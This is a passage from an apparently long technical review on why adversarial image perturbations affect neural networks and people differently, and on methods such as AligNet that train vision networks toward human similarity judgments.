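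Gaziv and colleagues judged only by eye that the changes were nearly invisible, and they measured the monkeys' neurons but not their behaviour. Changing IT activity can change behaviour, however. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) used a model to guide electrical stimulation and altered two monkeys' answers in a visual recognition task. Nobody has yet shown that a barely visible perturbation can change an answer by changing the activity of measured neurons.

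**Prediction without control.** Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*. The two networks predicted the responses of face-selective neurons in two macaques about equally well on natural photographs. The researchers then used each network to alter ten photographs in 11 graded steps, ranging from versions predicted to suppress a neuron to versions predicted to excite it.

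In the first monkey, the neurons' responses followed the steps much more closely for the robust network (average correlation 0.86) than for the ordinary one (0.47). In the second monkey, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.31. The robust network tended to change the contours of faces, while the ordinary one changed hair and fur. For pictures that one network predicted would excite a neuron and the other predicted would suppress it, only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the responses.

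These figures come from the five most reliable sites in each monkey and from only two networks. *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025) reports that an adversarially trained transformer also controlled neurons well, so the advantage does not depend on convolution. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* reports that the group's larger 2026 study also found that accurate prediction does not guarantee control. The networks that failed to control neurons tended to add fine detail that the neurons responded to weakly.

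So primate neurons do respond to small changes, as long as the network computing them depends on features that the neurons also use. This strengthens the case that people barely respond to perturbations from ordinary networks because those perturbations are poorly matched to primate vision.

Still, a network may have the features people use even if its perturbations only weakly affect their answers. In the 2026 study, some networks that could not drive neurons with their own pictures could still predict which pictures made by other networks would work. Such a network must contain information about what the neurons respond to, even though following its gradient mainly produces other changes. If the same is true of human observers, judging a network only by how far its perturbations shift people's answers would underrate it.

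## Theories of why people and networks agree and differ

A theory of how human and machine vision relate has to fit three experimental results. Perturbations computed on one ordinary network often fool other networks. The same perturbations also shift people's choices in the intended direction, but only by a few percentage points. Perturbations from adversarially trained networks, however, can make people name a different animal. Most proposed theories concern why networks fail and contain little about people, so their predictions for human observers are partly inferred.

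### Fragile patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that adversarial perturbations exploit real regularities in photographs. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person could see it. They define a feature as a function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of furriness. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and features scaled to average zero, a feature is useful if

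average of y · f(x) > 0

It is robust if it stays useful when an attacker makes the worst change δ that the budget allows to every image:

average of [ min y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

Ilyas and colleagues call a useful feature non-robust if an attacker can destroy or reverse its link with the label. To test whether these features are enough for classification, they trained networks on pictures that look mislabelled.

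1. Take a training photograph from CIFAR-10, such as a dog, and pick a target class, such as "cat".
2. Use an ordinary network to compute a small perturbation toward "cat". The picture still looks like a dog.
3. Label the picture "cat", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
4. Train a new network on these pictures alone, then test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

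When the researchers picked the targets at random, the new network labelled 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training. The animals that people could see in the training pictures were useless for predicting the labels, so the network must have learned from the perturbations. Gabriel Goh found that these perturbations also contained traces of robust features, which could account for a small part of the accuracy. A second version of the experiment guards against this by giving each class a fixed wrong label, so that every dog might be labelled "frog". A network that relied on the visible animal would then mislabel dogs in the test photographs as frogs, but the new network still labelled 43.7% of the photographs correctly.

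The account explains transfer between networks well, since networks that learn from similar photographs should pick up similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled pictures. The designs that learned more from them were also fooled more often by the original network's perturbations.

For people, the account fits most of the evidence. If people do not use fragile features, perturbations from ordinary networks should hardly affect them. Adversarial training discourages a network from using such features, so its gradient should point toward patterns people use too. But the account does not explain why people make so little use of patterns that would help them, and by itself it predicts no bias at ε = 2. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests a way to explain the bias, which is that many fragile features may respond to small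 parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A perturbation toward "cat" would then contain faint pieces of real cats, and a weak human preference for "cat" would be unsurprising.

Some adversarial perturbations do not use features of the data. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) classed a perturbation as a "bug" of one network if it hardly changed the combined output of four more copies of that network, trained from different random starting weights. Weak attacks on ordinary networks often relied on bugs, while stronger ones mostly used features. Bugs are also easy to disrupt. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, about 86% of adversarial pictures built not to transfer to other networks regained their original label, compared with 4.5% of ordinary ones.

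A bug in one network should not affect people. The experiments on people used pictures made by attacking several networks at once, and those with paired pictures also applied random transformations during the attack, which should have removed most bugs. Bugs are therefore unlikely to be the main reason people responded so weakly.

### Recognisable shapes in perturbations

*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* provides more direct evidence that perturbations contain features people can recognise. The researchers suspected that noise specific to each network was hiding these features, and that averaging over many networks would remove it. For each of 200 ImageNet photographs, they made ten slightly noisy copies, attacked every copy on each of 270 networks, and averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations. The perturbation from a single network looked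 like noise, but the average for a photograph of a shark showed the shark's outline.

The researchers rescaled the averaged perturbations to make them easier to see, then showed them to people without the photographs and gave them 20 classes to choose from. People chose the class of the original photograph 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% expected from guessing. The researchers did not test people on perturbations from a single network. A network that was not used to make the perturbations classified 56.0% of the averaged ones correctly, but only 5.5% of those from a single network.

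The parts of the perturbation that covered the object lowered accuracy more than the parts that covered the background. With changes of about five levels, perturbing only the object cut the average accuracy of four networks from 81.8% to between 32% and 37%. Perturbing only the background cut it to between 61% and 69%, although the background was slightly larger.

This is good evidence that networks rely partly on the same regions and shapes as people, but weaker evidence about why people lean toward "cat" when they compare two omelettes, because the shape people recognised belonged to the animal already in the photograph. An attack that only has to remove the correct label tends to produce a kind of negative of the object, which lowers the object's contrast. To bias people toward a new class, a perturbation must add something from that class.

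The researchers found such additions, but only between similar classes. A Siamese cat perturbed toward "tiger" gained stripes and orange fur, and a hen perturbed toward "cock" gained a larger, redder crest. They presented these pictures as examples and did not test people on them. For dissimilar classes, such as a car and a snake, they report that different networks make different changes, which tend to cancel out when averaged. The experiments with omelettes also used dissimilar classes, so nobody has yet shown that those perturbations contained recognisable pieces of the target.

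The researchers also suggest that recognisable features partly explain how networks learned from the mislabelled pictures that Ilyas and colleagues used. This is possible, but those pictures carried targeted perturbations made with a single network, and recognisable content is hardest to find in perturbations of that kind.

### Errors under noise imply errors nearby

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from the ordinary fact that networks make mistakes on noisy pictures. Suppose that the boundary between a network's right and wrong answers is flat. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value, and μ the share of noisy versions of a picture that the network gets wrong. The distance from the clean picture to the nearest error is then

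d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the same conversion as z in signal detection theory. With σ = 0.1 on a 0–1 scale and an error rate of 1%, d is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. A typical noisy version of a CIFAR-10 picture lies much farther from the original, at 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5.

Random changes mostly cancel out, as they did for the linear classifier that mistook a vase for a cat. Noise usually moves the picture about 0.1 along the direction that leads straight to the boundary, and more than 0.23 only 1% of the time, but an attacker can put the whole change into that direction.

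Ford and colleagues found errors at roughly the predicted distances in several networks, even though real boundaries are not flat. In one example, a network mislabelled 0.1% of the noisy versions of a panda photograph as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts such an error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any wrong label found an error much closer, at 0.024.

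A related theorem makes no assumption about the shape of the boundary. For any classifier with error rate μ under this noise, at least half of the noisy pictures lie within a distance of −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The theorem applies to the noisy pictures, not the clean originals, and assumes that the noise does not change the correct label.

People also misread noisy pictures, so they probably have adversarial examples of their own. As a control, Gaziv and colleagues used random noise with an L2 size of 30, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.077. If a person consistently misread 2% of the noisy versions of a photograph, half of all the noisy versions would lie within an L2 distance of 0.16 of a picture that the person gets wrong. In the same experiments, even the best perturbations needed a size of about 9 to make people choose the target class 10% of the time. Much smaller perturbations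 might therefore be able to fool people. However, the theorem assumes an observer who always gives the same answer to the same picture. Many human errors are slips that the same person would not repeat, so an attacker could not find pictures that reliably cause them.

The theorem also doesn't explain why people and networks share errors. Suppose that two observers each misclassify an image 0.23 away from the same picture, and that the two images lie in unrelated directions. In 3,072 dimensions, unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so moving the picture 0.23 toward one observer's error typically moves it only 0.23/√3,072, or about 0.004, toward or away from the other's. If nothing else linked the observers, perturbations would not transfer between networks or from networks to people. They transfer in both cases, so this account needs something like shared features to explain where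 the errors lie.

Ford and colleagues found that training on noise moderately improves resistance to attacks, as their account predicts. But in Feather and colleagues' metamer experiments, training on random noise did not make a network's synthesised images easier for people to recognise, so making fewer errors under noise does not necessarily make a network more like a person.

### Categories that fill almost all of image space

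Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose that a network's categories are far too large. They consider every possible image that a network calls "cat" with more than 90% confidence, and estimate how many dimensions this set has. To collect samples, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network's confidence passes 90%. For an ordinary network, the results still look like noise. The researchers then measure the variance λ of the samples along each of a set of perpendicular directions and calculate

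effective dimension = (Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ²

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the measured dimension is 10. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For photographs of one class, it is about 10, though another method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gives about 20. At ImageNet's resolution, the network's figure is over 130,000 out of 150,528, while the photographs still have about 20 dimensions.

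A simple model shows why this could matter. If a category is an ellipsoid with d dimensions in an image space with D dimensions, the expected squared distance from a random image to the category is about

(D − d)/6 + a term for the ellipsoid's limited width

The 6 appears because the squared difference between two random values from 0 to 1 averages 1/6. The category can match the image along its own d directions, but not along the remaining D − d. For CIFAR-10, the first term gives

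d = 20: (3,072 − 20)/6 ≈ 509

d = 3,060: (3,072 − 3,060)/6 = 2

The squared distance between two random images is 512, so a category with 20 dimensions is almost as far away as another random image. The figure of 2 is too low for the larger category, because many random images lie beyond the ellipsoid's edge even along its own directions. In simulations that include this effect, the squared distance falls from about 500 for the smaller category to about 50 for the larger one. The ordinary distance falls from about 22 to 7, but an L∞ budget of 8 allows a change of at most 1.7. The model shows that higher dimension can bring categories closer, but the remaining distance is still larger than a real attack can cover.

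Salvatore and colleagues then tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose accuracy under attack ranged from 0% to more than 70%. The more robust networks had categories with fewer dimensions, and these categories lay farther from random images. Even in the most robust networks, categories averaged about 250 dimensions. Samples began to look like the right animal in a few of these networks' smallest categories, such as a deer category with about 80 dimensions.

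These results fit the account, but the measures of dimension and distance overlap. A sample that has hardly moved from its starting noise keeps the noise's variation in almost every direction, so a dimension close to 3,072 partly reflects the short distance. Adversarial training could also change both dimension and robustness without one causing the other.

The comparison with people is less secure, because the researchers tested no people and used photographs as a stand-in for the human category. If we add faint noise to a photograph of a cat in any direction of image space, people will still call it a cat. The set of images that people accept therefore extends at least slightly in all 3,072 directions, so by a strict count it has as many dimensions as image space.

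This objection largely doesn't apply to effective dimension, because the formula gives little weight to directions with little variance. Suppose cat photographs vary equally in ten directions, with an average standard deviation of 64 levels per pixel value, and we add random noise of 20 levels. The noise raises the total variance by about 10% and the effective dimension only from 10 to about 12. Noise as strong as the variation among the photographs would raise the effective dimension to about 40.

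People also accept drawings, odd colours and cats against strange backgrounds, so the true human figure could be several times larger than 10 or 20. It is very unlikely to approach 3,060, because people do not call nearly every patch of static a cat. The objection therefore only slightly weakens the contrast with ordinary networks. Because nobody has measured the human figure, it weakens more seriously the claim that the most robust networks, at about 250, are still far from people. A fair comparison would have to explore the human and network categories from the same starting images and use people's answers to determine how far the human one extends.

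Fewer dimensions could explain why people resist attacks, but not why the attacks slightly bias people toward the target chosen for the network. This bias depends on the direction in which the categories lie. Salvatore and colleagues found that even in robust networks, the main directions of variation matched those of photographs only slightly better than chance.

### Convergence among capable systems

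In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that capable networks come to represent the world in similar ways, whatever their design or training data, because all the data come from the same reality. They argue that few representations work for many tasks at once, that larger networks are better at finding them, and that training favours simple solutions.

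To measure agreement between two networks, the researchers take each picture, list the pictures that each network represents as most similar to it, and calculate how much the two lists overlap. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks agreed more with one another.

If brains face the same problem as networks, they should converge on the same solution. In a small example, Huh and colleagues estimated the similarity of colours from how often they occur together in photographs, and separately from language models trained on text. Both methods gave roughly the arrangement that people perceive. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives the broader prediction that larger and more widely trained models should match brains better. Results from brain recordings are mixed. Perturbations from more capable networks should also influence people more, but the comparison between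 transformers and convolutional networks did not test this because the networks were almost equally accurate.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that imitate human performance, which could by itself make networks more human-like, even if other good representations exist. They also leave open how much convergence there is. Agreement between vision and language models rose with capability but reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

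*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that part of the apparent trend comes from the measurements. Some similarity scores rise with the number of units in a network even when two representations are unrelated. Many studies also compare every pair of layers and report the best match, which gives deep networks more chances to score well by luck. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs to compare, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304. Brain comparisons that report a network's best layer have the same problem.

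Their correction shuffles the images so that the two networks' responses are no longer matched by image, recalculates the score many times, and uses the results to set the zero point. After this correction, the trend toward agreement in the overall arrangement of images largely disappeared. Networks still agreed on which images were close neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. Overlap between neighbour lists is also less prone to inflation. With ten neighbours among 1,001 pictures, the average overlap expected by chance is 1%, however many units the networks have.

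This correction has not ended the dispute. In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the best score over all layers can remove the overall trend, so convergence on a larger scale remains possible. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to.

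Even the narrower form of convergence allows large differences between networks and people. A network could place wolves closest to dogs, as a person would, yet a much smaller change to a picture could move it from one category to the other. Comparisons based on ordinary photographs would miss this difference, because adversarial perturbations produce images that no camera would take. Researchers could test for it by including perturbed pictures when they compare how people and networks judge the similarity of images.

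## Training networks toward human judgments

Researchers can train networks toward human judgments, whether or not capable networks converge on human representations by themselves. Many attempts use judgments of similarity, because these contain information that labels leave out. A network trained only on labels learns that dogs, fish and trucks are different, but not that people consider a dog more like a fish than like a truck.

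### Choosing the odd one out

In the triplet odd-one-out task, a person sees three images and picks the one least like the other two. The third image provides a context for comparing the other two. A dog and a fish go together when the third image shows a truck, but not when it shows a wolf. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) explains that answers across many such contexts show what makes two objects similar in general.

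The largest collection of these judgments, THINGS, contains 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people about 1,854 photographs, each showing a different kind of object. These photographs can form about 1.06 billion triplets, so the answers cover less than half a percent of them. People who judge the same triplet agree only about two-thirds of the time, so the noise ceiling is about 67%, compared with 33% for guessing.

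A network can do the task without words. Its representation of each image is a list of numbers (a vector), and the similarity S of two images is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The odd one out is the image that doesn't belong to the most similar pair. To turn the similarities into probabilities, researchers apply softmax:

P(k is the odd one out) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)]

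*Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of choosing the odd one out from a fox, a cat and a starfish. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat, because they rely more on superficial features such as background colour and texture. Suppose a network represents each image with only two numbers, one for fur and one for a sandy background. The fox is (1, 1), the cat (1, 0) and the starfish (0, 1.5).

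| Pair | Similarity | Image left over | Probability that it is the odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and starfish | 1 × 0 + 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 | Cat | 55% |
| Fox and cat | 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1 | Starfish | 33% |
| Cat and starfish | 1 × 0 + 0 × 1.5 = 0 | Fox | 12% |

The network picks the cat, but without much certainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is 1.37 bits here. It would be 1.58 bits if all three answers were equally likely and 0 if one answer had a probability of 1.

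Suppose we multiply every image's first number by 1.5 and its second by 0.5. The fox and cat become the most similar pair, with a similarity of 2.25, and the network picks the starfish with a probability of 79%. The entropy falls to 0.93 bits. The network already represented both fur and background, and only their relative weight has changed.

### Which networks agree with people to begin with

Networks that classify photographs more accurately are not much better at predicting these choices. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports a correlation of 0.099 between accuracy on ImageNet and agreement with people on THINGS. Accuracy strongly predicted success on similar triplets whose correct answers came from the broad classes of CIFAR-100, a labelled image set, so the triplet format does not explain the weak correlation.

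The researchers then compared networks that differed in one property at a time. Neither architecture nor the number of weights had an apparent effect on agreement with people, but the training objective did. For example, networks trained to separate different images as well as match related ones agreed with people more than networks trained only to match related ones.

The paper also found that networks trained on captioned images, or on large and varied collections, agreed with people better than networks trained on ImageNet alone. There are exceptions. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) later reported that DINOv1, which learned from ImageNet without labels, scored 46.8% on THINGS, higher than the 43.2% scored by a version of SigLIP trained on captioned web images. In the same tests, three transformers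 trained on ImageNet labels scored 35–39%, barely above chance.

A likely reason for those low scores is that ImageNet classification rewards fine distinctions. A network has to separate 120 kinds of dog, but it can do so perfectly while representing dogs as no more similar to fish than to trucks.

### How AligNet works

Muttenthaler and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, developed a method called AligNet to add this broad organisation. They first described it in 2024 and published it in *Nature* in November 2025.

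The THINGS answers cover only 1,854 photographs, which are too few to train a network on directly. The network overfits, adapting to those particular photographs and losing some of its other abilities. When the team tried this, the trained networks nearly always did worse than the originals at learning ImageNet classes from one example each. AligNet instead uses the human answers to fit a "teacher", which then supplies similar answers about many more images.

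1. Take SigLIP-So400m, a network trained on captioned images, which represents each image as 1,152 numbers. Keep its weights fixed and fit a linear transformation, x′ = Wx + b, so that the transformed representations predict people's answers on THINGS.
2. Run the 1.28 million ImageNet training photographs through this teacher and group similar ones into clusters.
3. Make ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and a third from another. Record how probable the teacher makes each of the three answers.
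4. Train other networks, the "students", to give the same probabilities.

The first step fits probabilities because a single answer doesn't show how close the choice was. A statistical model of the THINGS data estimates how likely people are to give each answer, and the fit minimises

KL(p* ‖ q) + λ‖W − wI‖²

where p* stands for the estimated human probabilities and q for the teacher's. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p* log(p*/q), which is zero when the two match. In the second term, I is the identity matrix and w is the average of the numbers on W's diagonal. This term keeps W close to a uniform rescaling, which would leave every image with the same neighbours. The strength of this restraint is λ. The transformation raised the teacher's accuracy on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%.

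The fourth step, distillation, trains the student to minimize the same divergence between the teacher's probabilities and its own, with a penalty for moving its weights far from their original values. All of the student's weights can change, so its representations can change more deeply than a linear transformation of its output would allow.

Student networks trained on triplets of photographs picked at random were consistently worse at learning new classes from one example than those trained on triplets chosen using clusters. Choosing triplets by ImageNet's labels instead of clusters made almost no difference.

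No person judged any of the ten million triplets. If the teacher model's judgments differ from people's for some group of objects, every student model learns the same error. The seven main students had previously been trained on different data with different objectives, but they ended up with very similar scores and a similar arrangement of images. Since they were all trained to match one teacher, their agreement is not independent evidence that the arrangement reflects how people see the images.

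### Agreement at three levels

To test the students on new human data, the team collected judgments from 473 people about ImageNet photographs. This data set, called Levels, has three kinds of triplet. Coarse triplets show pictures from three categories, fine triplets show three pictures from the same category, and class-boundary triplets show two pictures from one category and one from another. Five people judged each triplet, and a network is correct when it picks the majority's choice.

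The table gives the range of scores across the seven students. "Plain teacher" means the students learned from SigLIP without the transformation fitted to human answers.

| Kind of triplet | Before training | Plain teacher | AligNet | One person against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 35–57% | 49–59% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine | 41–63% | 55–60% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Class boundary | 70–94% | 88–93% | 93–94% | 89% |

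AligNet improved coarse judgments most. Individual students scored 8–19 points higher than with the plain teacher, so the human answers made a large difference. A model can do well at one level and poorly at another. Before AligNet training, one of the ImageNet-trained transformers had the best class-boundary score, 94%, and the worst coarse score, 35%. In another, the nearest neighbours of lizards included plants and fruit with a similar texture, colour or background. After training, its lizards were close to other animals.

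On fine triplets, training on the human answers added between almost nothing and seven points, and DINOv1 did not change. Any gain is surprising, because THINGS has only one photograph of each kind of object and so has no comparisons within a kind.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that Google released in 2025, scored lower than all seven students on coarse triplets (61.3%) and at class boundaries (89.9%). On fine triplets, it also scored 61.3%, which was higher than five of the seven students. It answered in words, from instructions similar to those people received, so the test measured its stated choices rather than its representations.

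The students also became more likely to be uncertain about the same triplets as people. The team measured a network's uncertainty by its entropy and a person's by how long they took to answer. On coarse triplets, the correlation between the two measures rose from almost zero before training to about 0.4 to 0.5 afterwards.

### How a network can agree with people more than they agree with one another

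The network's score of 69% on coarse triplets isn't directly comparable with people's 62%. The human figure measures how often one person's answer matches the majority of the other four, while the network's figure measures how often its answer matches the majority of all five. A network can also outscore people without being more humanlike, because it can give the most popular answer every time, while a person's answers include personal quirks and slips.

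Suppose that only two of the three answers are plausible, and that each person has a 70% chance of giving the more popular one. That answer will win a majority among five people 84% of the time, so a network that always gives it will score 84%. For an individual, we need the majority of four others. If we break ties at random, the popular answer wins that vote 78% of the time. The individual then matches it with a probability of

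0.70 × 0.78 + 0.30 × 0.22 ≈ 0.61

A network can therefore score up to 84% where humans score 61%. Real triplets differ in how much people disagree, so 84% is not an estimate of the true maximum on Levels. But the example shows that the students could pass the human score and still be well below the best possible score. Networks can also pass the human score without training on human judgments, as some had already done at class boundaries before AligNet.

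### Gains on other tasks

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested whether a more human-like organisation makes a network more useful. They used one-shot learning, in which a network's weights stay fixed while a new last layer learns each class from one labelled example. Across four networks and ten sets of images, accuracy improved in 32 of the 40 cases. DINOv2's accuracy on cat and dog breeds rose 2.7-fold.

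The networks also got better at recognising members of a class that differed from their training examples, such as poodles when they had learned "dog" from Dalmatians. This makes sense if training moves the networks' representations of all dogs closer together. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that networks often mislabel and people do not, but an aligned transformer that had learned from ImageNet labels still got only 15.2% of them right. These photographs are unaltered, so the result does not show that the networks resist adversarial perturbations.

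Students of the plain teacher, which had not been fitted to human judgments, showed most of the same improvement in one-shot learning, presumably because SigLIP had learned from far more images than many of the students. Students of the fitted teacher did better in 80 of 110 comparisons, a small but statistically reliable advantage. The human answers may matter more for recognising unfamiliar members of a class, since even SigLIP-So400m improved at this after training on triplets that it had helped to produce.

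Broad organisation is also not enough for recognition. A network trained from scratch on the synthetic triplets alone nearly matched the other students on THINGS, but reached about 27% in one-shot learning on ImageNet, compared with 56% for a SigLIP model of the same size.

Training networks toward human judgments sometimes makes them worse. After this training, SigLIP was slightly less accurate on blurred or noisy photographs and on drawings and sculptures. SigLIP 2, a stronger successor, gained almost nothing on these and other difficult versions of ImageNet, and in some cases got worse. Networks that started out weaker tended to gain more, so the benefits reported for older networks may not carry over to newer ones. Applying the linear transformation directly to the smallest ImageNet-trained transformer reduced its agreement with people on fine triplets from 51% to 43%, although agreement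 on coarse ones rose.

Training a network to fit people's choices can make it match their broad categories but lose detail that other tasks need. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes how gLocal, a forerunner of AligNet, addressed this by adding a second objective that preserves each image's original neighbours.

### Other ways to change what a network learns

Similarity judgments about whole objects are only one possible source of guidance.

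| Approach | What it changes | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonization | Which parts of a picture affect the network's label | Maps of the parts that matter |
| DreamSim | Which pictures count as visually similar | Choices between two variations of a picture |
| Very coarse labels | How many classes the network must separate | No similarity judgments |
| Meta-learning | How strongly each feature of a fixed network counts | No similarity judgments |
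| Context-dependent similarity | How features count beside a particular picture | Choices of the pictures most like a central one |

Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced Harmonization in 2022. According to *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025), it trains a network to label photographs using the same parts of the image that people use, without losing accuracy. Importance maps, which mark those parts, are also the basis of the ClickMe comparisons, and training on them improved networks' match to monkey neurons. But two networks could both rely on an animal's head and still differ in whether they represent the animal as more like a plant or a fish.

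DreamSim uses finer judgments. For each of the roughly 20,000 triplets in its data set, NIGHTS, people saw a reference picture and two variations and chose the variation that looked more like the reference. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* reports that in a 2024 study by Shobhita Sundaram and colleagues, networks trained this way did better at counting objects, finding other pictures of the same object and dividing a picture into regions. *Beginning with You* (2025) describes using the same choices at the start of training. The loss falls to zero once the chosen variation is at least 0.05 closer to the reference than the other one.

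Networks can also learn directly from neural recordings. In the early monkey studies, this worked less well than training on object labels, perhaps partly because there was too little data. Even a recent set of macaque recordings covers only a little over 22,000 images, compared with ImageNet's 1.28 million.

Another idea is to train networks on images more like those people encounter, which the Ecoset image collection was designed to provide. Muttenthaler and colleagues used Levels to compare Ecoset-trained and ImageNet-trained versions of four network designs at three levels of abstraction. The Ecoset version agreed with people more in six of the 12 comparisons, including three of the four on coarse triplets. The ImageNet versions had a clear advantage only at class boundaries, by as much as 28 points. These results are more even than the paper's conclusion that Ecoset-trained networks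 agree with people less "in most abstraction settings."

Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute ImageNet's supposed advantage to its larger number of classes. *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models* (Mehta and Bonner, May 2026) reported that far fewer than ImageNet's thousand classes can work better. Mehta and Bonner took an existing network's representations of the ImageNet photographs and found the direction along which the representations varied most. Splitting the photographs at the median along that direction gave two classes. Adding a second direction gave four, and a third gave eight. They then trained new networks from scratch to sort photographs into between two and 64 of these classes.

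With as few as eight classes, the new networks' similarity matrices matched activity in the higher visual cortex of people and monkeys at least as well as those of an otherwise identical network trained on 1,000 classes. The new networks also matched the object similarities derived from the THINGS answers better than any other network in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3. Mehta and Bonner chose each network's best layer on one set of images and scored it on another, so choosing layers that happened to fit the test images cannot explain the result.

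The eight classes carry more information than their number suggests, because many of them came from CLIP, which had learned from captions, or from a network that had learned all 1,000 ImageNet labels. New networks trained on classes based on raw pixel values matched the brain less well than an untrained network did. But hand-made broad categories gave results similar to the main ones, so copying a capable network is not essential.

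The choice of measure may also favour coarse training. Most pairs of objects in THINGS belong to different categories, so a network can score well by separating animals from tools even if it confuses one animal with another. The result shows that broad distinctions are enough to produce the overall arrangement that people share, but not that a network with eight classes represents the differences between a wolf and a dog as people do.

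**Learning to learn.** In *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) suggest that human representations are organised as they are because people need to pick up new tasks quickly. In June 2026, they trained a model on thousands of small tasks, such as working out from a few examples that the current rule is "fabric items". The model received images through one of four existing vision networks. It learned a linear transformation of the network's output, while the network's weights stayed fixed. The researchers then tested the transformed representations alone.

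Agreement with people improved for all four networks on THINGS and in 11 of 12 comparisons on Levels. The new representations were also better at predicting activity in the higher visual cortex of three people and how people learn new categories. Predictions of how people learn which of two pictures earns a larger reward improved for only two of the four networks.

A control model learned the same tasks without having to work out each one from examples. It usually agreed with people less, which supports the idea that learning to learn matters in itself. Demircan and colleagues used no human judgments in training, but they created the tasks from features of a CLIP model. CLIP learned from captions that people wrote, so the training still reflected human ideas about which objects belong together.

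**Similarity that depends on context.** AligNet gives each image one fixed representation, but the features people compare depend on context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A standard model picks the dog as the odd one out because the other two are vehicles. When a picture of a deer is shown alongside them, people pick the canoe because the dog and cart pictures both contain animals.

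Their method, published in April 2026, calculates the similarity of images i and j in the context of image c as

S(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

where a small network computes the matrix A_c from the context image. With the deer as context, A_c gives more weight to features of animals and less to those of vehicles. This improved accuracy by up to 15% over a version that ignored context, and it helped networks that had already gone through AligNet too.

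The human data came from a somewhat different task. People saw a picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like it. The researchers turned each response into six triplets, each containing the two chosen pictures and one of the six rejected ones, and counted the rejected picture as the odd one out. A model could therefore score well by learning to pick out the picture that people had found less like the central one. The improvement is real for this task, but it may be larger than it would be if people had compared the three pictures with one another.

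### When the best fit picks the wrong network

Researchers also commonly use linear transformations, like the one in AligNet's first step, to compare networks. They fit one for each network, then treat the network that best predicts people's answers as the best model of human vision. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether this method can identify the correct network when it is already known.

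1. They fitted a transformation for each of 20 networks to the THINGS answers, and made each network's simulated answers as variable as real ones.
2. They chose one network to play the part of the human participants and had it generate a new set of answers.
3. They fitted all 20 networks to these answers from scratch and checked which one best predicted answers about images left out of the fitting.

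If the method works, it should identify the network that produced the answers. It did so in fewer than 80% of the simulations, even with 4.2 million answers to learn from. A random pick would be right 5% of the time, so the method is informative, but some errors remained even after adding more data stopped helping.

The errors were systematic, in that some networks tended to win on answers that others had produced, and some tended to lose on answers they had produced themselves. Avitan and Golan link this mainly to how much the transformation rearranges a network's representations, but also to how many dimensions the result effectively has. In the fox example, two multiplications were enough to make a network that groups by background group by fur instead. For a representation with 1,152 numbers, W has about 1.3 million adjustable values, so networks that organise images quite differently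 can end up making nearly the same predictions.

The simulations may understate the difficulty, because one of the 20 candidates was always exactly right. In real experiments, every candidate is an imperfect model of the human visual system, and the method has to find the closest one.

This does not undermine AligNet as a way to build networks that agree with people. The students were tested on Levels with new photographs and new participants, and were not fitted to those participants' answers. But the teacher's 61.7% is poor evidence that SigLIP resembled human vision before the fitting. SigLIP's original 44.2% is more informative about that. The same caution applies to Demircan and colleagues' results on brain activity, which depend on fitted linear predictions. By contrast, Mehta and Bonner's main comparisons fit only the choice of layer to the human data.

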